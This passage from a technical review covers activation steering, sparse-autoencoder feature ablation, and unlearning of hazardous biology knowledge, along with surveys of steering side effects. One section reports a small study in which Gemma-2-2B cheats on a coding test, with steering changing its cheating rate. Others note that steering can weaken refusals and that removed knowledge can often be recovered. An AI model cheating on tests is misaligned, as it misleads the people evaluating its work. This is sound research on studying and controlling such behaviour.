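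A second test suggests that the intervention was weak in general. The model labelled each scenario as paper or realised, a task much closer to the direction's supposed meaning than choosing a wager. Steering at +100 raised the share labelled realised from 14.0% to 19.8%, and steering at −100 lowered it to 12.0%. Both changes had the expected sign but were small, and the labels were only 52% accurate without steering. The test also used a slightly different direction, and some prompts contained the instruction twice. Since steering barely changed the labels, the lack of change in the wagers is only weak evidence that the distinction has no effect on the model's bets.

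Walsh and Barkett also compared matched prompts without steering. Pairs that differed more along the direction did not differ more in their wagers (correlation 0.07). This result doesn't depend on the choice of steering strength, and it supports their conclusion better than the steering does. However, both tests cover only one layer of one model, and the steering acted only on the final token.

### Choosing where to steer by causal effect

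In a more successful experiment, the researchers chose where to steer by measuring effects on the output. Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, worked with individual attention heads. To find heads that control verse, they ran the model on "Respond in verse" and "Respond in prose" versions of the same question and saved both replies. They then reran the prose version, replacing one head's output with its output from the verse run, and calculated

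score = log P(verse reply) − log P(prose reply)

where both probabilities come from the patched model given the prose prompt. A high score means that this head alone makes the verse reply more likely relative to the prose one. They ranked every head by its average score over 50 pairs of prompts and steered those at the top.

They compared these heads with heads chosen at random and with heads whose activations gave the most accurate probes. The tasks were writing in verse, criticising a user's work more frankly and refusing requests. The three models tested had 10.7 to 14 billion parameters. A reply counted as a success only if a judge model gave it full marks for the concept, relevance and fluency, which excluded replies that steering had reduced to nonsense.

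Averaged over all tasks, models, steering methods and settings, steering succeeded 40% of the time with heads chosen by causal effect, 34% with heads chosen by probes and 27% with random heads. The gap was wider for verse when the steering method used differences of averages. In OLMo-13B, for instance, the three rates were 34%, 12% and 11%. An experimenter who chose heads with probes could have concluded that verse was hardly editable in this model.

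The advantage reversed on verse in Qwen-14B when the researchers overwrote each head's output with an average instead of adding a difference. The heads chosen by probes then did better, with 45% against 20%. Steering a random 3% of heads could induce frank criticism every time, so success on that task is weak evidence of what the chosen heads represent.

Sankaranarayanan and colleagues also report success rates of at least 80% while steering no more than 5% of the heads, except for refusal in the SOLAR model. These figures come from the best settings on the same 50 prompts they used to choose the heads. On separate datasets, success ranged from 20% to 80% for verse, 40% to 80% for refusal and 10% to 30% for frank criticism.

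### Why both signs need testing

If a feature promotes a behaviour, adding it should increase the behaviour and ablating it should reduce the behaviour or leave it unchanged. *Emotion steering moves cheat*, a small study posted on the forum LessWrong, describes a feature for which adding and ablating both increased cheating. The evidence is weak, so the study is more useful as an illustration of the problem than as a finding about cheating. The forum automatically rejected the post as machine-written, and the experiments used a single model with 2 billion parameters. The two judge models also agreed only moderately on what counted as cheating, with a kappa of 0.44, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

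Gemma-2-2B was given a coding test that it could pass only by cheating. Ablating a feature associated with cheating raised the cheating rate by about 25 percentage points, and injecting the feature raised it by about as much. Someone who tested only one intervention could have concluded that the feature promotes cheating, if they tested injection, or restrains it, if they tested ablation. The study's author thinks both interventions disrupted the model's deliberation in general.

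Another direction, which the author built from stories about AI agents acting with and without authorisation, did have opposite effects when added and subtracted. In one scenario, the model cheated 65% of the time without steering, 20% after subtracting the direction and 72% after adding it. The direction had little or no effect in some other scenarios.

*Emotion steering moves cheat* also reports that probes predicted cheating from the end of the prompt with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.90 under ordinary cross-validation. When the author held out a whole condition, the AUROC fell to between 0.49 and 0.52, which is chance. The probes had mostly learned to recognise conditions with high rates of cheating, so there may have been no general signal for cheating to edit at the end of the prompt.

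### How to read a failed edit

A robotics experiment shows how an edit can fail before it tests anything about the model's decisions. In *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on the activations of π0.5, a model that controls a robot from images and instructions, to estimate how much of a task remained. The probe was accurate (R² = 0.95), but its estimate barely changed when they swapped the object named in the instruction. The estimate probably depended on the images alone, whatever task the robot was given.

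Bhardwaj and colleagues then changed the activations at the first layer by the smallest amount that would move this probe's reading by the desired 0.2. Probes at the later layers showed no change, and the robot's actions did not become more like those from later in the task. They conclude that progress is not steerable. A safer, narrower conclusion is that this edit did not survive past the first layer, so the experiment cannot show whether progress as represented in later layers guides the robot.

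When steering fails, activation patching can help show whether the site or the vector was wrong. *Decodable but Not Actionable* (2026) used patching on language models given geometry problems, where a probe decoded constraints such as "parallel". Restoring the clean activations at layer 4 recovered the probe's prediction at rates of 75% to 84%. Steering with a difference of averages, at the highest reported strength, produced the targeted answer in at most 7% of cases, and random directions did about as well. The patching result shows that the layer 4 activations affect what the probe decodes later on, but the test didn't measure whether they affect the model's answer. If patching had changed the answer, the steering failure would have suggested that the vector was wrong.

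Liu also tested a more flexible edit at the same site, training a small network to move overthinking activations at layer 16 towards the average for correct answers. Unlike a fixed vector, the network could change each activation differently. It raised accuracy by 2.8 points (p = 0.025), correcting 140 wrong answers but making 104 correct ones wrong. Because the network used the same kind of labels as the fixed vectors, this result suggests that the earlier failure was partly due to the method. However, the gain is smaller than the variation between unsteered runs. Training a network on shuffled labels would test whether the gain depended on the labels.

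| Control | How it helps to interpret a failed edit |
|---|---|
| Steer a similar behaviour that is known to respond, at the same layer and strength | If this fails too, suspect the code or the operating point |
| Patch in the activation from a prompt where the concept differs | If the answer changes, the site matters and the vector is probably wrong |
| Read the edited concept with probes at later layers | If they register no change, the edit did not last |
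| Increase the strength in both directions until fluency declines | If the text breaks down before the intended behaviour changes, a larger dose will not help |
| Add random directions of the same size | If they also do nothing, the edit may be too small for any direction to work |
| Compare the confidence interval with the smallest effect that matters | If the interval includes that effect, the result is inconclusive |

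Even with these controls, a failed edit supports a claim only about the methods and sites tested. Liu's study comes closest to showing that a readable signal resists editing, because it varied the vector, layer, strength and model. It supports the claim that fixed linear steering does not usefully correct these medical errors in two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The evidence from Xun and from Walsh and Barkett is weaker because neither study showed that an edit of the same size at the same site could change the behaviour. As Shafran and Geva's three-factor account predicts, a small edit can fail in one context and work in another even when the model uses the concept, so a null result in one setting is poor evidence about others.

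## Feature ablation tested against a retain set

Retain sets are standard in machine unlearning, which aims to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain data, such as private records or hazardous biology. Researchers pair the retain set with a forget set, which covers what the model should lose. *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues, 2025) describes the ideal result as a model that nobody could distinguish from one trained on the retain set alone. Retraining a large model is too expensive, so researchers approximate that result and test the approximation on both sets.

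Most methods do this by training the model further. Others suppress sparse-autoencoder features while the model runs, which makes them feature-ablation experiments.

### Selecting features by how often they fire

Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, tried this on two Google models with about 2 billion parameters, gemma-2b-it and gemma-2-2b-it. They wanted to remove knowledge covered by the biology part of WMDP, a benchmark whose multiple-choice questions stand in for hazardous knowledge. Their main procedure had four steps:

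1. Run the model on forget text related to bioweapons and on retain text from Wikipedia, and record the share of tokens on which each feature is active, or "fires".
2. Discard every feature that fires too often on the retain text, for example on more than 1% of tokens.
3. Rank the remaining features by how often they fire on the forget text, and keep the top 10, 20 or 50.
4. While the model answers questions, set a selected feature to a fixed negative value wherever it fires, and leave it alone everywhere else.

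Suppose a feature for commas fires on 5% of tokens in both the forget set and the retain set. A feature for viruses fires on 4% of forget tokens and 0.2% of retain tokens, and a feature for laboratory animals fires on 1% and 0.1%. Step 2 discards the comma feature, and step 3 ranks the virus feature above the laboratory animal feature.

The 1% limit applies to each feature separately, so ten features that each fire on 0.9% of retain tokens would all pass, although together they could affect up to 9% of those tokens. Whether a feature passes also depends on the retain text. Wikipedia covers so many subjects that a feature for ordinary virology may fire rarely enough to pass, even if it would fire throughout a nurse's questions about vaccines.

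Zeroing the features did not work. Farrell and colleagues tested one feature, which fires on text about natural selection and adaptation, on a question about antibiotic resistance in bats. Setting the feature to 0 left the probability of the correct answer above 0.99. That probability began to fall when they set the feature to between −10 and −15, and at about −20 the model gave a wrong option a probability above 0.99. The feature's highest natural activation was about 11, and it never goes below zero on its own. Setting it to a negative value therefore resembles steering away from the feature more than removing it, and the change in the answer doesn't show that the model needs the feature to answer the question.

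A negative clamp also makes stray activations harmful. A clamp of −20 shifts a feature at 8 by 28. If the same feature fires at only 0.1 on an unrelated sentence, the clamp still shifts it by 20.1, whereas zeroing would shift it by 0.1.

Farrell and colleagues also tested whether it mattered which features were clamped. They kept the selected features as triggers but clamped randomly chosen features instead. In gemma-2-2b-it, this caused much less unlearning and did more damage to general text. In gemma-2b-it, it worked about as well for unlearning as the original method, so the selected features may have served only to detect the topic in that model.

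### Side effects on exams and general text

Farrell and colleagues measured side effects by testing accuracy on the US history, geography, computer science and human ageing questions in MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. They also measured the increase in next-token prediction loss over 50,000 tokens of web text. To exclude lucky guesses, they kept only exam questions that the model answered correctly under all 24 orders of the four options, which left 300 MMLU questions for gemma-2-2b-it. Accuracy therefore starts at 100%, so the test cannot detect answers that change from wrong to right.

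They compared clamping with Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which trains a model to produce scrambled activations on forget text and unchanged ones on retain text. In gemma-2-2b-it, at similar levels of unlearning, clamping reduced MMLU accuracy more than RMU did but increased loss on web text less. Which method is safer therefore depends on the measure used. The MMLU questions they used also left out harmless biology, where clamping biology features would probably do the most damage.

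A lower WMDP score may partly reflect lost exam technique rather than lost knowledge. The longest option is correct in 42% of the WMDP biology questions. Gemma-2b-it answered 172 questions correctly in every order of the options, and it got 39 of those right in every order even without seeing the question. The MMLU questions give some protection against mistaking lost technique for lost knowledge.

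### Clamping only when the topic comes up

In *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025) made the clamp harder to trigger. They used harmless biology text as the retain set when selecting features, and their Clamp Prime method acts only when a feature's activation exceeds a threshold slightly above zero. A second method, Refusal Clamp, uses the selected features only as triggers for clamping another feature, which is always the same. They tested both methods on gemma-2-2b.

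| Method | WMDP biology accuracy | MMLU accuracy (selected subjects) |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 58.6% | 57.1% |
| RMU | 31.5% | 58.3% |
| Clamp Prime | 29.9% | 55.2% |
| Refusal Clamp | 27.2% | 53.5% |

Guessing scores 25%, so all three methods removed most of the measurable knowledge. The clamps lowered MMLU accuracy by 1.9 and 3.6 points while RMU did not lower it, which does not fit the claim by Khoriaty and colleagues that their method has fewer side effects than RMU. Refusal Clamp still comes first on their combined score, with 0.82 against 0.81 for RMU. The score multiplies the share of above-chance accuracy kept on MMLU by the share lost on WMDP, so more forgetting on WMDP can offset damage on MMLU. Khoriaty and colleagues also acknowledge that using Wikipedia as RMU's retain text probably favoured their method on subjects close to biology, such as human ageing.

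Muhamed and colleagues decide whether to clamp features once for the whole text instead of separately at each token, a method they call dynamic guardrails. For each input, they compute ρ, the share of tokens on which at least one selected feature fires. They compute the same share for every passage in the retain set and typically use the 95th percentile as the threshold. If an input's ρ exceeds the threshold, they clamp the selected features at every token. Otherwise they leave the model unchanged.

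Suppose the threshold is 0.08. A prompt with firings on 30 of its 200 tokens has ρ = 0.15, so the clamp applies. A history question with one stray firing in 200 tokens has ρ = 0.005, so the clamp does not apply, whereas the method of Farrell and colleagues would have edited that token.

The edit applies in full to inputs above the threshold and causes no drift in those below it. By construction, about 5% of the retain passages fall above a 95th-percentile threshold. For other harmless text, the rate depends on how much the text resembles the forget set, and could be far higher for a virology lecture.

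Dynamic guardrails cut gemma-2-2b-it's accuracy to 29.64% on WMDP biology questions that the model had reliably answered correctly, and kept 99.34% on MMLU. The method of Farrell and colleagues reached 59.22% and 99.03%, and RMU reached 50.00% and 99.47%. The MMLU test had 305 questions, so 99.34% means two errors and 99.03% about three. For each method, Muhamed and colleagues reported the setting that lowered WMDP accuracy most while keeping at least 99% on MMLU. The MMLU scores are therefore high because of the selection rule, and the same questions were used to choose the settings and to measure the damage. *AbsTopK* (2025) uses a similar rule to score sparse autoencoders.

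A second comparison gives better evidence for the guardrail. At clamp strengths above 100, clamping on every input lowered MMLU accuracy, while conditional clamping kept it above 99% and produced at least as much unlearning. Muhamed and colleagues also switched from selecting features by firing frequency to selecting them by average squared activation. This change alone lowered WMDP accuracy by a further 8% on average at the same clamp strengths.

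They also tried overlapping forget and retain sets. With the Harry Potter novels as the forget set and a fan encyclopedia as the retain set, the score for knowledge of the novels fell from 33.9 to 1.8, while the retain score rose from 35.3 to 37.1. With BBC news articles in both sets, the forget score fell from 29.5 to 0.4 and the retain score from 26.8 to 25.7.

Later work refines both the trigger and the features. *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) trains a classifier on feature activity and sets its threshold on retain examples to meet a chosen false-positive rate. *Neuralyzing the Trace* (2026) trains the autoencoder itself to separate forget concepts from retain concepts. This may help because ordinary autoencoders often represent several concepts with the same features, so suppressing one concept can degrade others, as *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated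 Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) explains in a study of image generators.

### Unlearning in robot policies

Robots controlled by vision-language-action models sometimes close the gripper on empty air and carry on as if they were holding the object. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) call this state hallucination. In *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models*, they used sparse-autoencoder features to reduce it. They compared feature activity in failures involving hallucination, other failures, and successes without hallucination. They then picked the five features most associated with hallucination and the five most associated with those successes, each within a particular region of the camera image.

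They trained adapters, small sets of added weights, to lower the first group of features on hallucinated runs and raise the second group on successful ones. The correction stays in the model, so they did not have to clamp the features while the robot ran.

| Model and simulator | Hallucination rate, before and after | Clean success rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Plus | 70.0% → 44.0% | 16.0% → 52.0% |
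| π0.5, RoboCasa | 40.0% → 22.9% | 39.0% → 52.4% |
| Average | 55.0% → 33.5% | 27.5% → 52.2% |

Lee and colleagues also compared individual runs before and after the edit. The edit turned 40% of the failed executions into successes, and the success rate nearly doubled. But on average, 11% of the task executions and events that had gone well no longer did. Some of this loss may be ordinary variation between runs, which repeating the runs with the original policy would measure.

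Removing the retain objective from training lowered the clean success rate from 52.2% to 48.3%, so the objective helped only modestly. It strengthens the features linked to success, whereas a retain set usually only holds behaviour constant. All the simulated tasks involved picking up an object and placing it elsewhere, so the results provide little evidence about drift in other skills, such as opening a door.

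### Removal and suppression

Clamping a feature while the model runs leaves the parameters unchanged, so the knowledge returns when someone removes the clamp. Methods that change the parameters might remove it permanently. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, distinguishes three levels of unlearning. At the first, the model stops producing the material under ordinary prompts. At the second, the knowledge is weaker but partly recoverable. At the third, neither the outputs nor the internal representations contain it. The survey describes reaching this third level as an open challenge.

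Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, tested this with 25 facts about the 1986 Challenger space shuttle disaster. A direct question names the disaster and asks for a fact, such as how long after liftoff the shuttle broke apart. A reverse question gives the fact and asks for the shuttle. An indirect question describes the disaster without naming it. After RMU training on direct questions, Llama-3.2-3B revealed 4% of the facts when asked directly, 80% when the researchers added indirect questions and 100% when asked in reverse.

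The test is strict, because a fact counts as forgotten only if none of its rephrasings reveals it. Guessing may also raise the score on reverse questions, since few space shuttles exist. But when Peleg and colleagues trained on more varied questions, three of the six methods left at most 4% of the facts recoverable on any question type, while RMU still left all of them recoverable.

Other tests from 2026 also point towards suppression. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) reports that a model can often infer a removed fact from related facts it still has. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026), "forgotten" information returned after a little further training. Muhamed and colleagues likewise found that further training gradually weakened their guardrails. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) amplifies internal features tied to the removed material and checks whether the behaviour returns.

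Recovery is inconclusive without a comparison to a model that never had the knowledge, because such a model might also learn or infer it quickly. *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (2026) made this comparison with image classifiers and found that those trained from scratch without the forget images often still recognised them fairly well. A model can therefore have some success on the forget set even after complete removal.

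### Choosing the retain set

A researcher needs separate retain examples for selecting features, setting the threshold and strength, and running the final test. Peleg and colleagues show that testing on reused examples can be misleading. Negative Preference Optimization (NPO), which trains a model away from its old answers, raised accuracy from 27.7% to 76.5% on the retain questions used in training but lowered it from 36.0% to 20.8% on new questions equally close to the topic. Choosing features or settings allows less overfitting than training, but picking the best of many settings on the test questions biases the result in the same way.

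The test should also cover several kinds of closeness to the forget set. For the Challenger disaster, Peleg and colleagues used questions like these:

| Kind of question | Example | Error it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Same subject, different fact | When did the shuttle Challenger first fly? | The model loses everything about the shuttle |
| Related subject | What happened to the shuttle Columbia? | The loss spreads to similar events |
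| Same form | How many seconds did Usain Bolt take to run 100 metres? | The edit responds to the wording |
| Shared word | How deep is the Challenger Deep? | The edit responds to a name |
| General knowledge | When did Julius Caesar die? | The edit causes broad damage |

After RMU training, accuracy on general knowledge fell only from 86% to 84%, but accuracy on other facts about the shuttle fell from 44% to zero. That training had not included questions about those other facts. Peleg and colleagues added such questions to the training and used their own method, JensUn++, to remove four topics in turn. Accuracy fell by 5.3 points, from 44.0% to 38.7%, on the questions closest to the removed topic, and by 2.6 points on the most distant ones.

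*What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) found the same pattern using the distance between activations, and *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) studied it in image classifiers. A researcher who plans to clamp features can first count how often they fire on harmless prompts and include the prompts with the most firings in the test, just as she can compute h·d before a projection. *PreUnlearn* (2026) develops a related audit to estimate, before unlearning begins, the damage it is likely to do.

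She should also test prompts that mix topics. *RA²* (2026) describes models that still answer a plain retain question but become unstable when a harmless prompt mentions something related to the removed topic. A model may also refuse to discuss neighbouring subjects. To detect such refusals, *Harmonizing Multi-Objective LLM Unlearning via Unified Domain Representation and Bidirectional Logit Distillation* (2026) adds options such as "I do not know" to multiple-choice questions about those subjects.

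Multiple-choice tests can miss damage to a model's writing, because the model only has to prefer one of four options. In *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) compared multiple-choice and open questions on a 7-billion-parameter model after RMU had removed hazardous biology knowledge. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, fell only from 58.5% to 57.4%. But on 105 harmless open questions about neighbouring topics, the average quality of the answers fell from 7.8 to 4.5 out of 10, and 45.7% of them received the lowest score, 1. For example, the unlearned model could not give a coherent answer about how virology relates to medicine. A language model scored the answers and may have made mistakes, but incomplete or incoherent answers are easier to judge than subtle changes in behaviour.

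Ko and colleagues also trained a second model to search for questions that the unlearned model answered badly. On the resulting set, 98.7% of answers received the lowest score. This shows that failures exist beyond the obvious neighbours, but it doesn't estimate how often ordinary users would meet one, because the search kept the questions that failed. When Ko and colleagues added the discovered failures to the retain set of another unlearning method and repeated the process, the search found new failures in each of three rounds.

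Evaluators also need to choose their scoring rules in advance. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) gives an example in which models that wrote malformed answers were hard to tell apart by their multiple-choice results. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) found that conclusions can depend on whether the evaluator compares the probabilities of the option letters or of the full answer texts.

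### Counting changed answers

Even a well-chosen retain set can hide drift if the researcher reports only average accuracy. Suppose a model answers 1,000 retain questions before and after a clamp:

| | Right after | Wrong after |
|---|---|---|
| **Right before** | 588 | 12 |
| **Wrong before** | 8 | 392 |

Accuracy falls from 60.0% to 59.6%, a net loss of four correct answers, but 20 answers (2%) changed between right and wrong. Others may have changed from one wrong option to another, which this table does not count. A report should therefore give the number of answers that went from right to wrong, the number that went from wrong to right, and the total number that changed at all. If the model samples its answers at random, the researcher also needs to run the unedited model twice to see how many answers change without any edit.

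Pairing the answers also makes the estimate more precise. The standard error of the net change is about √(12 + 8)/1,000, or 0.45 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval from roughly −1.3 to +0.5 points. Treating the two runs as unrelated samples would widen the interval to more than four points on either side of the estimate. If the clamp were equally likely to break and to fix an answer, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 8 would occur about half the time. There is therefore little evidence of a net loss, even though some individual answers changed.

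If none of 300 independent items changes, the 95% upper bound on the true rate of change is still about 1%. This comes from setting the chance of seeing no changes, (1 − p)³⁰⁰, equal to 0.05 and solving for the true rate p. Dividing 3 by the number of items gives approximately the same bound, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 unchanged items. At a rate of 1%, a service that handles a million similar requests would respond differently to 10,000 of them. By a similar calculation, the two MMLU errors in 305 that Muhamed and colleagues observed are compatible with an error rate of up to about 2%, even before accounting for the settings having been chosen on those questions.

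The items must also be independent and resemble the inputs the model will receive in use. If a researcher writes 300 prompts as 15 versions of each of 20 questions, the results for versions of the same question will tend to change together. In the worst case she has only 20 independent items, and the upper bound rises from 1% to about 14%.

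## Surveys of side effects across many behaviours and tasks

A retain set reveals drift only in the behaviours it measures. If the developer who wanted shorter replies tests her model only on exam questions, she won't learn that her direction also makes it agree with users more often. Several groups have therefore run broad surveys, steering a model towards one behaviour at a time and scoring its replies on many others.

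### Drift across nine areas of safety

In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) applied five steering methods to three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They steered hallucination (making up facts or contradicting the supplied text), social bias and refusal. They then scored the models on 18 datasets covering nine areas, including reasoning, moral and political judgement, and social behaviours such as sycophancy (agreeing with users uncritically).

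To summarise drift, they squared the change on each dataset outside the target area, averaged the squares and took the square root. Suppose steering raises one score by 10 points, lowers another by 10 and leaves a third alone. The average change is zero, but this measure gives about 8.2 points because opposite changes don't cancel. It counts improvements as drift, and random variation in the scores tends to increase it.

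Drift was largest in social behaviours and in moral and political judgement, where it exceeded 10% on Llama-3.1-8B and reached about 5% on the other two models. It stayed below 2% in reasoning, so a developer who checks only reasoning benchmarks is looking where drift is least likely. The direction of drift was hard to predict. Steering against hallucination moved political answers by as much as 28% to the left in some cases and 25% to the right in others. It could also make Llama-3.1-8B less likely to refuse harmful requests.

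Siu and colleagues steered only five behaviours because they needed enough contrasting examples to build each direction. That is too few to show whether side effects follow a general pattern.

### Measuring 67 behaviours against one another

In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) listed 67 behaviours, such as empathy, use of analogies and caution with numbers, and studied them in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. For each behaviour, they computed a direction as the difference between average activations at one middle layer, using about 50 pairs of prompts. They treated a direction as valid only if steering with it reliably changed the score for its own behaviour. They still measured the behaviours without valid directions, since steering with other directions could change them.

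The measurement had four steps:

1. For each direction, find the widest range of positive and negative strengths at which the text stays sound. The unsteered model's perplexity on the text, a measure of how surprising it finds the words, may rise by at most 20%, and the text may not become too repetitive.
2. Choose five evenly spaced strengths in that range and generate four replies at each strength to each of 96 prompts. The prompts cover six kinds of situation, from ambiguous requests ("Book me a flight.") to coding and emotional support.
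3. Have a judge model, Gemma-4-31B, rate every reply on all 67 behaviours, nearly all of them on a scale from 1 to 4.
4. For each prompt, fit a straight line to the scores as the strength increases. Average the slopes over the prompts and multiply by the width of the range.

Suppose researchers steer a model towards concision at strengths of −0.02, −0.01, 0, 0.01 and 0.02, and the average empathy scores are 2.6, 2.5, 2.4, 2.3 and 2.2. The slope is −10 points per unit of strength. Multiplying it by the 0.04 range of strengths gives a side effect on empathy of −0.4 points. Using all five strengths makes the estimate less dependent on any one setting, and a side effect counts only if it tends to grow with steering strength.

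The results form a cross-effect matrix, with a row for each steered behaviour and a column for each measured one. Filling it took about 128,000 replies per model. Effect sizes are comparable only within a model, because the limit on damage to the text allowed very different steering strengths in different models. The largest permitted push was 0.8% to 6% of the typical length of an activation vector for Gemma-3-4B, and 30% to 80% for Qwen2.5-7B.

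The matrix for each Gemma model has 3,432 entries to test, not counting the effect of each direction on its own behaviour. At the usual 5% threshold, about 170 of them would look significant even if steering had no side effects. Ong and colleagues therefore used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which is meant to keep false positives to about 5% of the entries counted as significant. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last rank k at which the p-value is no more than 0.05 × k/3,432, and counts every entry up to that rank as significant.

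| | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validated directions | 52 | 52 | 47 |
| Significant side effects | 1,124 of 3,432 (33%) | 1,676 of 3,432 (49%) | 1,562 of 3,102 (50%) |
| Median size of a significant effect | 0.20 points | 0.25 points | 0.25 points |
| Significant effects above half a point | 7% | 23% | 22% |

On average, steering one behaviour changed between 22 and 33 others. Most changes were modest, but a few reached a full point. In Gemma-3-4B, steering the model to explain its policies more clearly raised its initiative (how often it offers unrequested suggestions) by 1.09 points. The medians include only effects that passed the test, and the design could rarely detect effects smaller than about 0.1 points, so the typical effect over all pairs is smaller than these medians.

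Random directions changed the scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the calibrated strength. This suggests that the side effects depend on which direction is added, not just on the size of the disturbance. But the control covered only six cells and one random seed, which is too few to show how often a random direction has a larger effect. There is better evidence that the matrix is repeatable. When Ong and colleagues rebuilt it separately from each half of the prompts, the two versions had a rank correlation of 0.73 to 0.86.

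### One pattern behind many side effects

A single pattern accounts for about 64% of the variance in the matrix in all three models. In this pattern, every row is the same profile multiplied by a number specific to the steered behaviour. Suppose the profile is +0.3 for giving examples and −0.2 for punchy writing, and the multiplier is 2 for initiative and −1 for minimal answers. Steering towards initiative then changes the two scores by +0.6 and −0.4, and steering towards minimal answers changes them by −0.3 and +0.2.

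The directions range from elaborate to terse. Those at the elaborate end produce more suggestions, examples and step-by-step teaching, while those at the terse end reduce all three. This fits the case of the developer whose direction for short replies also removed a medical warning.

The shared pattern remained after Ong and colleagues corrected for the judge's possible tendency to score longer replies higher. They measured how each score rises with length in unsteered text, subtracted that trend from all the scores and rebuilt the matrix. The pattern still explained 71% to 76% of the variance. When they scored unsteered replies on the same 67 behaviours, the largest shared pattern explained only 9% to 10%, so overlap between the behaviours' definitions doesn't explain the pattern under steering. Steering seems to change how much the model elaborates, and many behaviours change with it.

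Reply length is therefore an easy first thing to check in a new direction, but length alone explained at most 19% of the variance in side effects. Between 43% and 50% of the significant side effects were due mostly to something other than the main pattern, including most of the effects on safety-related behaviours in the two Gemma models.

### Why similar directions are a poor guide

Researchers often check for possible side effects by computing the cosine similarity between two directions. If a new direction is nearly perpendicular to the one for honesty, they expect steering with it not to affect honesty. Cosine similarity is symmetric, so this check predicts the same side effect whichever direction they steer with.

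Side effects between two behaviours can be asymmetric. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose its uncertainty more often, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. This can happen because the direction that induces a behaviour may differ from the direction that predicts how strongly the model shows it. Suppose v_A = (1, 0) induces thoroughness and v_B = (0, 1) induces disclosure, and that the thoroughness score rises with the activation's dot product with r_A = (1, −1) and the disclosure score with r_B = (1, 1). Adding v_A then raises both scores, while adding v_B raises the disclosure score and lowers the thoroughness score.

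| Steering | Change in thoroughness | Change in disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Add v_A | +1 | +1 |
| Add v_B | −1 | +1 |

Steering with v_A raises behaviour A, and steering with v_B raises behaviour B. But steering with v_A also raises behaviour B, while steering with v_B lowers behaviour A, even though the cosine similarity between v_A and v_B is zero, which would suggest no side effect either way.

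Ong and colleagues found that 18% to 26% of the pairs of behaviours with significant effects in both directions had effects of opposite sign (39, 95 and 53 pairs in the three models). Any symmetric measure must get at least one of the two signs wrong for each of these pairs.

The other 74% to 82% of pairs had matching signs, so asymmetry cannot be the only reason cosine similarity predicts side effects badly. Cosine similarity explained 6%, 1% and 19% of the variance in side effects on behaviours left out of the fitting. The best of several refined versions explained 19% to 23%, but Ong and colleagues chose the best version for each model after seeing the results. Similarity to a refusal direction showed no positive correlation with the measured effect on refusal, so low similarity is not evidence that steering will leave refusals intact.

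### Forecasting a side effect before steering

Ong and colleagues propose a forecast that treats the steered and measured behaviours differently:

predicted effect of steering i on j = ⟨Wvᵢ, rⱼ⟩

Here vᵢ is the direction for the steered behaviour at the layer where the researcher adds it. The matrix W maps vᵢ to an estimate of the resulting change in activations four or five layers later. The probe rⱼ, fitted at that later layer, predicts the judge's score for behaviour j. The angle brackets denote a dot product, whose sign predicts whether steering will strengthen (positive) or weaken (negative) behaviour j.

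Suppose v = (1, 0) and r = (0.2, −0.8). Their dot product is 0.2, which predicts a rise. But if the layers in between apply a map W that turns (x, y) into (x, 0.5x + y), then v becomes Wv = (1, 0.5). Its dot product with r is 1 × 0.2 + 0.5 × (−0.8) = −0.2, which predicts a fall.

Both W and the probes come from unsteered replies, between 1,288 and 2,039 per model. W, which is fitted by ridge regression (linear regression that penalises large weights), therefore describes how activations at the two layers vary together without steering. This may differ from how the later layers respond to steering.

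To test the forecast, Ong and colleagues held out one behaviour at a time, as either the steered or the measured behaviour, and compared the predicted ranking of its side effects with the measured ranking. They included only the 37 to 46 measured behaviours that their probes could read well.

| Method | What it requires | Rank correlation with measured effects |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | Both directions | 0.14 to 0.28 |
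| Probe without W, ⟨v, r⟩ | Ordinary replies | 0.22 to 0.34 |
| Full forecast, ⟨Wv, r⟩ | Ordinary replies | 0.27 to 0.39 |
| Probe applied to the actual shift | Running the intervention | 0.27 to 0.45 |
| Copying the most similar behaviour's effects | A measured matrix | 0.32 to 0.52 |
| Ceiling set by measurement noise | Repeated measurement | 0.79 to 0.91 |

The forecast beats cosine similarity but falls far short of the ceiling. The fourth row replaces the estimate Wv with the shift that steering actually caused, which improves the result only slightly. The main source of error is therefore the probe, which learned to detect a behaviour in ordinary activations and may misread steered ones.

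The forecast is better at predicting whether a behaviour will rise or fall. Among the 10% of side effects it predicted to be largest, it gave the right sign in 68%, 78% and 71% of cases, while always guessing the more common sign was right in 50% to 58%. However, cosine similarity was right in 66%, 75% and 67% of its own top 10%, and the forecast's lead over it was not statistically significant in any model. The forecast's clearer advantage is that it also covers behaviours with no working direction, for which cosine similarity cannot be used.

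A simpler rule predicts the size of side effects better than the forecast does. The rule is to average each measured behaviour's response to all the other directions and predict that the most sensitive behaviours will again change most. When this rule picked five behaviours for each new direction, 42% to 54% of the picks were among the largest effects, compared with 25% to 34% for the forecast. Some behaviours are easier to disturb than others. The choice of measured behaviour explained 34% to 49% of the variance in effect size, while the choice of steered behaviour explained 5% to 15%.

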